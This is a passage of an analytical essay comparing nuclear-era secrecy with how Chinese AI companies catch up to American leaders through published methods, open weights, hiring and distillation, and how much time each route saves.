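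The French team under Frédéric Joliot refused to join a pact to withhold such results. They doubted that everyone would keep to it, and feared that losing the credit would cost them research funding. A muddled American news release had also convinced them that a group in Washington had already announced the same result. On 22 April 1939 they published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper prompted the physicist George Thomson to warn the British government and begin experiments, and led German physicists to write to their education ministry and War Office. It may also have prompted Igor Kurchatov and others to write to the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

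One paper therefore helped start two state programmes, perhaps three. But a group at Columbia University had made similar measurements and was ready to publish them, so withholding the French paper would have delayed the news only if every other laboratory had also withheld its results.

The secrecy plan worked a year later. In June 1940, as Germany was overrunning France, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded American journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee was holding back the sensitive ones, without government involvement. Szilard had already talked colleagues into withholding two important results that spring. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, so it could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons down. Louis Turner of Princeton had worked out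 that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, now known as plutonium, that should also split.

German scientists measured carbon themselves later in 1940, got it wrong, and switched to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Soviet scientists did not seriously consider carbon at first either. Weart thinks publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, but that is hard to judge because Germany never put anything like American resources into its project. The secrecy also kept the figure from Britain, an ally. French physicists who had escaped there were committed to deuterium, and the British followed them in thinking carbon an unlikely choice.

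### Flerov's letter

Georgii Flerov helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, according to the Nuclear Museum. He sent a paper to an American journal, and the editors printed it because they feared that refusing it would show they had something to hide. According to *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), a discussion of Gordin's book on the first Soviet bomb, Flerov noticed that nobody in America had responded to his paper and that a field once full of excitement had gone quiet. He wrote to a scientist on the State Defence Committee that "the stamp of silence has been laid on this question", and took the silence as the best sign of intense work abroad. When that letter had no effect, he wrote to Stalin.

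Flerov was a Red Army lieutenant at the time and had seen the foreign journals by chance, according to Scientific Russia's short biographical note *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. The army recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence confirmed that the West was working on a bomb.

So the physicists' censorship gave away the existence of the project it was meant to protect. This probably did the Americans little harm, because Moscow had obtained a stolen copy of the British MAUD report in October 1941. Flerov's letter was still useful to a government that suspected its spies were passing on disinformation, since no foreign service could have planted his conclusion. A country without spies in Britain would have learned much more from the silence, but it would not have learned about carbon or plutonium, the discoveries that would have saved it time.

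### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), in which the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth described how the United States had made the bomb. Six of its thirteen chapters deal with making plutonium or separating uranium isotopes, and one deals with the bomb itself.

The scientists who wanted the report thought citizens of a democracy needed the facts. General Groves wanted a fixed line between what people could discuss and what they could not. He protected technical details but let Smyth describe which production methods had worked, since he expected the newspapers to work that out anyway. Szilard objected that the report "clearly indicates the road along which any other nations will have to travel". Other critics argued that it was more important to protect the choice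 of methods than the technical details, because anyone who knew which methods worked would find the details while pursuing them.

The Soviet Union had published a careful Russian translation of the Smyth Report by 1946, and the American physicist Arnold Kramish compared it with the original in 1948. The first American edition had mentioned that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect very nearly stopped the plutonium reactors at Hanford from working. Some products of fission absorb neutrons and can stop the reaction unless the operators run the reactor at higher power. The American editors cut the sentence about poisoning from the second edition. The Russian translation mostly followed the second edition, but Kramish found that it included the deleted sentence. Evidently someone in Moscow had compared the two editions, and the cut may have drawn attention to what the Americans wanted to hide.

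The supply of plutonium seems to have determined the date of the first Soviet test, so a warning about a reactor problem could have brought the test forward. Nobody knows by how much, because that depends on how long Soviet engineers would have taken, without the warning, to recognise the problem when it arose in their own reactor.

The report's greatest advantage over the spies' material was probably that anyone could read it. Only Beria and Kurchatov saw everything the spies sent, but Kurchatov could give a printed book to any engineer. The translation circulated widely, and the writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn recalled having a copy for two nights in a labor camp. The report also gave Soviet officials a second source for checking the intelligence reports, though a suspicious reader could have wondered why the Americans had published it.

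The historian Barton Bernstein, who contributed to the discussion of Gordin's book, thinks it unclear how much the Smyth Report sped up the Soviet bomb, because so much of the Soviet programme is still secret. The report's contents suggest that it saved little time. It did not mention implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium with explosives that the Nagasaki bomb used. Nor did it explain that the simpler method, firing one piece of material into another, would fail with plutonium. Schweber and Wellerstein consider that fact the most valuable thing the Soviets learned from Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall. It accounts for most of the one to two years that espionage may have saved. The report's chapters on separating uranium did not help much either, since the Soviets had no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

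### What leaks from an AI laboratory

AI laboratories let out methods, finished models, people and news, and each saves a follower a different part of the work.

A published paper gives a follower a method. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in enough detail for others to build one. DeepSeek has published techniques such as MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs to run, and GRPO, which takes less computing than earlier ways of training a model by rewarding good answers. A reader still has to find the data and the computers, and to make many small choices the paper leaves out, though code is easier to copy exactly than the wiring of a laser.

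Any government with enough suitable chips can run an open-weight model the day it is released. The government's lag then equals that of the best open-weight model, which was four to six months in early 2026 by Epoch AI's figures. For most countries this saves more time than any other route, but they depend on someone else for the next model.

People who change jobs take tacit knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that researchers move in both directions between companies with a lot of computing power and companies with little. The richer companies can pay more. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions also stay there. On balance, staff moves probably favour the leaders,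 but a single senior person can take a lot of knowledge to a follower, which a count of moves would miss.

Finally, a follower can learn where to put its effort just from hearing that something works. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect, after the idea that once runners hear someone has beaten that time, they manage it too. The physicists of 1940 could at least try to keep quiet about their work, but an AI company can't do so for long because it needs to sell the product.

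### AlphaFold 2 and o1

The value of news and a rough outline is clearest when the leader has published little else. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks, won an international contest by a wide margin at the end of 2020. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information.

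David Baker's team at the University of Washington built RoseTTAFold, which was somewhat less accurate than AlphaFold 2. The team had finished a distant second to DeepMind in the same contest. The contest takes place every two years, so the team seems unlikely to have closed such a gap before the next one without knowing that DeepMind had reached that accuracy and roughly how. If so, that knowledge saved the team more than a year.

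Baker's group was unusually well placed to benefit from open publication. It had worked on predicting protein structures for over twenty years, the data were public, and the program needed far less computing than a large language model. A follower that lacked any of these advantages would have saved less time.

The closest parallel in language models is o1, which OpenAI released as a preview in September 2024. It was the first widely known reasoning model, one that works through many intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI explained in general terms that it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting things right, but it published no training recipe and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Several other laboratories had reasoning models within months. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after o1, and published the weights.

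DeepSeek also seems to have come close to o1, a leading model, using a tenth of the computing to train R1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 computing operations, compared with perhaps 4 × 10^25 for o1, though it calls the o1 figure a guess.

The time that news of o1 saved DeepSeek is harder to estimate. DeepSeek published GRPO, an important part of the method it used to train R1, in early 2024, before OpenAI announced o1. It might have built a reasoning model within a year or so without that news. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs, and if that is true, some of the time saved came from those outputs. R1 did not bring DeepSeek level with OpenAI, which had announced o3, a better reasoning model, a month before R1 came out.

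### Why methods do not close a tenfold gap in computing

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI concluded that companies with so little computing probably could not make up for it by copying methods.

Copying the leader's methods is very valuable to a follower, but mostly because it keeps the gap from growing, since a better method helps everyone who uses it. Suppose the leader has 10 units of computing and the follower has 1, and the leader finds a method that doubles what a unit can do. The leader is effectively 20 times ahead until the follower copies the method, and then 10 times ahead again. After five such discoveries, the leader would be 320 times ahead of a follower that had copied none of them and still 10 times ahead of one that had copied them all. Some methods favour the leader even when both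 have them, because they help larger models more. Epoch AI gives the transformer as an example.

Copying also takes time. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would have to train a new model, which might take three months, while the leader kept advancing. In practice, the follower must first find out what works. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more of their computing on experiments than on final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could copy the leader's results directly.

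The leaders read the followers' papers too. When a follower releases an open model and describes its methods, the leaders can use any that are better than their own, and they have more computers to use them on.

Companies short of chips may invent better methods because they have to. They may also take more risks, since a failed experiment costs less on a small training run than on a huge one. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for Congress's commission on China, gives shortage as one reason Chinese laboratories now play a central part in the innovations behind frontier models. But Epoch AI points out that many of the most notable advances, including the transformer and reasoning models, came from companies with a lot of computing, such as Google and OpenAI. Luong's main examples are large "mixture-of-experts" models, which activate only the relevant part of their weights for each piece of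 text, and step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek made both more popular but invented neither, so these examples are better evidence that Chinese companies improve and spread methods than that they invent more than the leaders do.

Epoch AI describes its evidence as limited and does not rule out that another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could let a poorer company catch up. It also has to explain why China's lag has stayed near seven months despite the shortage of chips. Its tentative explanation is that the gap in computing power has not changed much either. If so, copying has been good enough to stop the lag growing, as the arithmetic would lead one to expect.

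### American developers on Chinese models

DeepSeek built some of the smaller versions of R1 on Meta's open-weight Llama models. American companies now also build on Chinese models. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released its own version of R1, retrained to answer questions that the Chinese government censors. That spring Nvidia built a set of mathematics models on Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

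By March 2026, developers had put more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to Luong. That was the largest such family on the site. The figure shows that the models are easy to adapt, but many of the derivatives may be trivial, and it doesn't show how many of the developers are American.

Price is one attraction of open models. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index, at about a quarter of the price. American universities and small companies gain the most, because they could not afford to train such models. OpenAI or Anthropic would gain little from the weights of a model months behind their own, though they can learn from its methods.

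### How much less the leaders share

The leading American companies release weights only for models well behind their best. OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, on 5 August 2025. Two days later it released GPT-5, which scored 150, without releasing its weights. At the leaders' recent pace of about 14 points a year, the 9.2-point gap equals about eight months of progress.

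Meta has moved furthest from openness. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but the company did not release the weights of Muse Spark, its main model of April 2026. Just before the model's launch, Meta was planning to offer open versions eventually. Some Chinese companies are also becoming more closed. Alibaba has sold access to its Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus models without releasing the weights. Baidu, by contrast, became more open in 2025, when it opened its ERNIE 4.5 model after the success of DeepSeek's R1.

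The decline in what companies publish about their methods is harder to measure. Luong explains that companies withhold methods because their advantage comes partly from their knowledge of training, choice of data and design of computing systems, which they can protect as trade secrets. Epoch AI's figures for training compute give a rough indication of the decline. It rates its figure for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 as "confident" and its figures for GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 as "speculative", and lists none for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Much of this secrecy began before 2025, however. For example, OpenAI did not disclose the size of GPT-4 in 2023. A count of the papers that companies held back in 2025 and 2026 would be better evidence, but they have little reason to release one.

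By May 2026, the American laboratories' decision to publish less had not yet visibly lengthened China's lag. The lag had averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025, and the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were four to six months behind in the first five months of 2026. This suggests the leaders' papers were not what kept China close. Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods, so they can learn from each other when the Americans don't publish, and they got a long way towards matching o1 without a paper. But the followers may have made up for the missing papers by relying more on other routes, such as distillation, in which case the papers could have been shortening the lag by several months. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has suggested that the gap with the United States may really be widening, though Epoch AI quotes him in a discussion of China's shortage of chips.

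Secrecy about weights would mainly hurt countries without a company that trains its own models. Such a country would be left with the last model it had downloaded, and its lag would grow by a month every month. China's best companies train their own models and would lose little if Alibaba or Moonshot stopped releasing theirs.

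## What does distillation give a follower?

Distillation means training one model on another's answers, so a follower can use it even when the leader publishes no methods and releases no weights. A US official said the government believes it is the main reason Chinese models have come so close to American ones. It probably saves the leading Chinese companies a few months, mostly by reducing how much of their scarce computing power they need. This estimate is rough because nobody outside those companies can compare their models with the ones they would have built without answers from American models.

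### Where the teacher's answers enter training

A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability and then picking one of the likely ones. Distillation in its original form copies those probabilities. If the stronger model, the teacher, gives token i the probability pᵢ and the weaker model, the student, gives it qᵢ, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

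−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ,

which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If the teacher gives one token 70 per cent and another 25, the student learns from a single example that the runner-up would also have been a good choice.

Companies that sell access to a model generally don't reveal all these probabilities. The customer sees only the token the teacher picked, k, so the sum reduces to −log qₖ. The student needs many answers to learn what one full set of probabilities would have taught it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, therefore prefers "synthetic data" for what most people now call distillation. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* he calls it arguably researchers' most useful method for improving models from day to day.

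Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, then on smaller sets of good examples, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems it attempts itself. The teacher model can help at every stage. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four ways it can do so.

The simplest form of distillation is to have the teacher write examples for the student to imitate, such as finished programs. A developer can also collect the teacher's reasoning steps, which show the student how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. American companies usually hide these steps for that reason. The teacher can also clean data by finding duplicates and errors in text the developer already has. It can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. This requires a capable grader when the work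 is hard to check, such as a large program rewritten in another language, but not when it is as simple as a sum.

Chinese researchers have described some of this work openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* in The Straits Times. In November 2024, two months after OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of o1's answers. A cheaper OpenAI model translated them, and the researchers trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the resulting 10,750 examples. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 to write training material in languages other than Chinese.

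A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to a company short of chips because the American model answers a difficult question once and the Chinese team can reuse the answer repeatedly. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on distillation too much could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Similarly, Glitz and Meyersson found that East Germany's spying tended to crowd out the country's own research.

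### How it differs from copying an engine

Soviet engineers copied British jet engines such as the Nene by taking them apart, but a company that distils a model never sees inside it. It sends the model questions and trains its own model on the answers until the two give similar responses. The new model can differ from the original in size and design, and its weights won't match. The equivalent for a jet engine would be building one from records of a Nene's thrust at each throttle setting, which nobody can do.

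A follower can distill the leader's model without understanding how that model works. But it still needs its own chips and data, much as the Soviets needed their own factories. It also learns only about the subjects it asks about, so a company that asks only about programming learns little about law. The 55 engines Britain sold the Soviets, by contrast, contained every part, whether or not an engineer had thought to look at it.

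Britain also couldn't take the engines back, whereas a company that sells access to a model can close an account, change what the model reveals or keep the model private. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it doesn't sell to the general public.

A follower that only distils must wait for the leader to release a better model, so it will always be at least a little behind. This limits a follower less if it also does its own research. Lambert points out that Anthropic's smaller model, Claude Sonnet, was for a time better than its larger one, Opus, partly because Anthropic had trained it on the outputs of unreleased versions of Opus. He thinks Chinese models could overtake American ones in a similar way, but that this is unlikely.

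### The scale that Anthropic and the US government allege

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges (requests and the model's answers) with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the companies mostly sought reasoning, programming and the use of software tools, which it considers Claude's most distinctive skills.

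The numbers then grew quickly. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges from April to June. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported over 151 million by Alibaba and 23 million by Moonshot from May to July, and 12.1 million by DeepSeek in 14 days of July. The September counts add up to 186 million, more than eleven times the February total.

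The two figures for Alibaba are inconsistent. Anthropic said that Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so July can account for at most about 93 million of the 151 million. That leaves at least 58 million for May and June, twice the number Anthropic had given the senators for April, May and June together. Presumably Anthropic found more of the accounts later. If so, the September figures may be too low as well.

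Not every exchange gives a developer something to train on, either. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as the work of its Kimi model. Moonshot saved at least some of these for training, but the customers chose the questions, and a researcher would probably have chosen different ones. Alibaba also used Claude for work that wasn't distillation, having it help build training systems and do research on model design.

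Anthropic has commercial and political reasons to present the problem as large. It competes with these companies and supports American controls on chip exports, and it argued in its February post that distillation strengthens the case for those controls. It says it traced the accounts through technical records and, in some cases, evidence from other companies, but outsiders can't check most of this.

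The US government has since made the same accusation. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the NSA published an advisory with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes their claim that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

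The advisory also calls DeepSeek's claim to have trained its V3 model for $5.6 million misleading, because the figure leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the models that DeepSeek allegedly used for V3 and its reasoning model R1, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. Those two came out in the summer of 2025, more than six months after the first V3, so they could have helped only with later versions. DeepSeek may well have used older American models for the first version, but the list is poor evidence about that version's cost. SecureWorld also notes that the agencies offered no independent accounting.

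### The replies from China

None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Moonshot had already denied that distillation explained the performance of Kimi K3, its July 2026 model, and credited its own changes to the model's architecture. The advisory says K3 learned from Anthropic's Fable 5, which had been out for little more than a month when K3 appeared. That is enough time to add examples from Fable 5 near the end of training, but not to build a model around them.

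China's Ministry of Commerce replied to the advisory the next day. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless, said developers everywhere use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The ministry had said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

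The charge of a double standard has some force. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had at least partly distilled OpenAI's models and said that AI companies generally do this to each other. American developers also trained their models on other people's writing, often without asking, and some face lawsuits over it. But pointing to a double standard doesn't answer the accusation about fraudulent accounts. Chinese officials were a little more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing concrete.

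The advisory says the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but it doesn't accuse Beijing of directing them. The claim of awareness is an inference, and SecureWorld found no direct evidence for it in the advisory. Chinese policy documents encourage distillation for industry but don't tell anyone to distil American models.

### Whether distillation is theft

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs without permission. A customer who does so breaches a contract, but Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, argues that American law offers little support for calling it theft. Copyright does not cover text that a machine wrote without enough human authorship. Distillation does not by itself copy a patented method. Trade secret law protects only what its owner takes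 reasonable steps to keep secret, which is hard to claim for answers that anyone with an account can get.

He thinks the law against computer fraud is more promising because it can cover people who use false identities to regain access after a company has cut them off. But under the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling in Van Buren v. United States, merely breaking a website's terms generally doesn't violate that law.

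Sokhansanj wrote in July that the trade secret argument would be stronger if distillers could obtain the full reasoning that companies hide, but that there was no evidence of this. In September Anthropic reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had extracted this full reasoning. A court that accepted Anthropic's account would find that the two companies had taken something ordinary customers can't see.

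The US government may act without settling the question. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration distinguishes legitimate distillation, which it considers vital to open models, from covert distillation on an industrial scale. In July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions and the Entity List, a trade blacklist whose members need a licence to receive American technology. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* recommends starting with that list because it requires only reasonable cause to believe that a company threatens national security. The government put Z.ai on the list in January 2025, well before the company was accused of distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so a listing evidently doesn't stop distillation by itself.

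### What the experiments show

The best public figures come from models that DeepSeek itself distilled. It trained several smaller models on R1's answers, four of them built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Epoch AI compared their scores on competition mathematics (AIME), broader mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The size in the table is the number of weights a model uses for each token.

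| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much distillation appears to save depends a great deal on the test. Epoch AI found that it cut pre-training compute, the computing used in the first stage of training, by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH but only by a factor of several on the science questions. The 14-billion-parameter model kept most of its teacher's mathematical ability at well under half the size. The smallest model did respectably on MATH but scored nearly two thirds lower than R1 on the harder competition problems.

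This is also close to the best case for distillation. R1 is an open-weight model that shows all its reasoning, and DeepSeek was distilling its own work, so it could ask as many questions as it liked. A company distilling Claude has less access to the model.

Other evidence suggests smaller savings. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as much text. Because it also used improvements other than distillation, Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper limit. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to be several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and people who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. But the small models often do worse on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge.

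Epoch AI guesses from this evidence, with low confidence, that distillation can cut the computing a follower needs severalfold, but not by the factor of ten that separates the poorer companies from the leaders. The guess is about broad ability, and a follower that wants only one narrow skill might save much more.

Followers seem able to collect enough data. A developer can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens by February. He thought that could meaningfully improve the later stages of training, since Olmo 3 had used 20 billion tokens for imitation and could reasonably have used ten times as many. On the same assumption, the 186 million exchanges that Anthropic counted in September for Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek together would come to 1.9 to 4.7 trillion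 tokens, more than 400 times what it takes to distil R1.

CNAS compares Lambert's estimate with the 6.4 billion tokens of examples that DeepSeek used for R1. It says that even a third of Lambert's total would be orders of magnitude larger, but a third is about 8 to 21 times as large. That third is also an average, and DeepSeek's share was much smaller. By Lambert's method, its 150,000 exchanges come to at most about 4 billion tokens, and he expected them to have a negligible effect on its next model.

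Sokhansanj concludes that distillation may matter less than people think, because DeepSeek made so few of the exchanges and still built one of China's best models. That was a fair point about the February figures, but they cover only what Anthropic had detected on its own service, and the advisory accuses DeepSeek of also using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

### The follower's own reinforcement learning

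Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial, mainly because the best models now depend on reinforcement learning, which needs the student's own attempts. The reward makes the steps the model took more or less likely next time. If another model took those steps, the reward gives little information about what the student would have done. Generating the attempts uses most of the computing in this stage, and a follower has to do it on its own chips.

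DeepSeek showed in its R1 paper that a model can even learn to reason without examples to imitate. It trained one version by reinforcement learning alone, straight after the first stage of training. That version was less efficient and behaved oddly in some ways, but it worked. A company that lost access to American models could therefore still build a reasoning model, though it would need more computing.

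A teacher can considerably reduce the number of attempts a model needs. Suppose an untaught model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts. It needs about 1,000 attempts on average to produce each success it can learn from. If it first imitates good examples and its success rate rises to one in ten, it needs only about ten. CNAS argues that the gains compound, because a model that can attempt harder problems learns better strategies, which help it with even harder problems.

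The teacher can also help during reinforcement learning, by grading attempts or writing new problems. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude as a grader, so a follower whose model must make its own attempts can still depend on the teacher. But a company must build for itself the skills of writing good problems, catching students that cheat the grader and running the whole system on thousands of chips. Lambert judges from their published research that the Chinese companies are excellent at this.

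A follower could also train its models on answers written by people instead of a stronger model's outputs. American developers pay experts in mathematics, science and law to write out solutions, and China has plenty of such experts. Human answers cost more and take longer to collect, and CNAS notes that China's industry for supplying them is underdeveloped. That may mean Chinese companies depend on American models, or only that they have little reason to build the industry while American models are a cheaper source. In the second case, losing access to those models would hurt them less in the long run than at first.

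### Why nobody has run a clean test

A proper experiment would train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data. Outsiders can't do this because they lack the company's unfinished model, its private training data and the collected answers. CNAS estimates that such training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The result might also soon be out of date, because developers keep finding new uses for a teacher model. A follower could run smaller versions, and probably has, but it has no reason to publish the results.

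Anthropic has studied distillation on its own models and reports "significant uplift" in programming, reasoning and tool use, from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. This is useful evidence that distillation works, but "significant" is vague, and the finding doesn't show how much the Chinese companies gained. Lambert warns that outputs from a particular teacher model sometimes make a student model worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand.

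Benchmark scores don't settle the matter either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on practical tests of programming and science than on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce that pattern if practical skills are easier to extract, but so would tuning models to well-known public tests, or a decision by Chinese companies with few chips to concentrate on the skills customers pay for.

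CNAS therefore also argues that capable companies in a ruthless market would hardly spend so much effort on distillation if it weren't worthwhile. That shows distillation is worth its cost to them, but each answer costs little, so the benefit needn't be large. Two people who know the Chinese companies told Reuters that distillation is only one factor in the companies' progress, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. A US official quoted in the same article called it the main factor. Both sides had an obvious interest in what they said.

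### The gap in computing power

Distillation is more useful to a follower with few chips. Just Security cites an October 2025 analysis by the US Federal Reserve that put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent, a ratio of about five to one. The later estimate from 80,000 Hours was sixteen to one. The two estimates probably differ as much because they counted different things as because the ratio changed. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of making more chips in China. It says the data centres American companies are building could widen the gap.

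When Claude answers a Chinese company's question, it runs on chips that Anthropic pays for. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more computing power and says it is much easier to arrange than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. Anthropic counters that using the answers on a large scale also takes advanced chips, so export controls still limit what a distiller can do. Both are right, because distillation moves some of the work onto the teacher's chips, but the student still has to do its own training.

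The saving in computing can be turned into a saving in time with one more assumption. If the leader's effective computing (its chips multiplied by its improvements in efficiency) grows by a factor r each year, then a method that cuts a follower's needs by a factor s is worth

12 × log s / log r months.

If r is 10 and distillation cuts the computing needed to a third, it saves the follower nearly six months. If r is 4, it saves more than nine. These figures are probably too high, because computing is not the only thing holding the follower back. ChinaTalk estimated that all kinds of borrowing together, including published methods and hiring, save about seven months. Distillation is only part of that, so three to five months seems a reasonable guess for companies that use it heavily.

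### Defences and what they cost

The companies defend themselves mainly by hiding the model's reasoning, checking who their customers are, looking for patterns that suggest someone is collecting training data, and sharing what they find. Anthropic says it is also changing its models so that their answers are less useful for training without being worse for customers.

More controversially, the September advisory suggests that companies quietly give worse or altered answers to accounts they suspect, because a distiller who knew about the change would look for a way around it. SecureWorld and The Next Web object that companies will sometimes suspect the wrong customer. A business that sends millions of similar requests for honest reasons could get poor answers and never know why. The agencies do say that companies should tell safety researchers about such changes.

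The surest defence against distillation is not to sell access to the best models. Lambert thought in February that no leading company would stop selling outside developers access to its models, and that stopping distillation completely was almost impossible. He may be right about the second point, but a partial defence can still delay a follower.

### The delays of November 2026

The closest thing to a test came in late 2026, when Chinese companies were finding it harder to collect answers from American models. In late November, Reuters reported in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that Z.ai had missed its plan to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai hoped to finish the model by the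 end of the year. If the source was right, the safeguards had so far delayed it by at most a month or two.

The safeguards had also slowed Moonshot down, according to another person. As Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to use, it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta. This is therefore a weak test of how a follower would do without any teacher model, since Moonshot could switch to others.

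Another reason for caution is that all the sources are anonymous. Z.ai's new model also has roughly 3 trillion weights, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, which it released in the same week, and that jump alone could have caused a delay. People inside a late project may also prefer to blame American obstruction. On the other hand, Moonshot had publicly denied that distillation explained K3's performance, so an insider who says that losing access to distillation has slowed the company is admitting something awkward.

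A new American rule on computing then threatened much longer delays. Chinese companies can't freely import Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent them in other countries until the Commerce Department's rule closed most of that route on 19 November. Anyone supplying American chips to a data centre abroad now needs an export licence if the centre provides more computing than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips to companies from China and other embargoed countries (Cornelißen 2026, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*). The department also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying American companies.

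An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, 750 of them would need two months for the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates for R1. In practice they would need perhaps six months, because chips seldom run near their peak in training. That many chips are enough for experiments and small models, but not for a frontier model of late 2026.

Moonshot is especially exposed to losing foreign computing because it rents the computers it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers. According to a report in The Information that Cornelißen cites, Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for Kimi K3. Moonshot has released a major model every six months since July 2025. A person who knows its operations said the company expects that interval to reach twelve months or more if it loses foreign computing entirely, which would put Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027. The person also said that chips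 available in China could not replace the lost computing. Moonshot is now trying to rent in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their chips.

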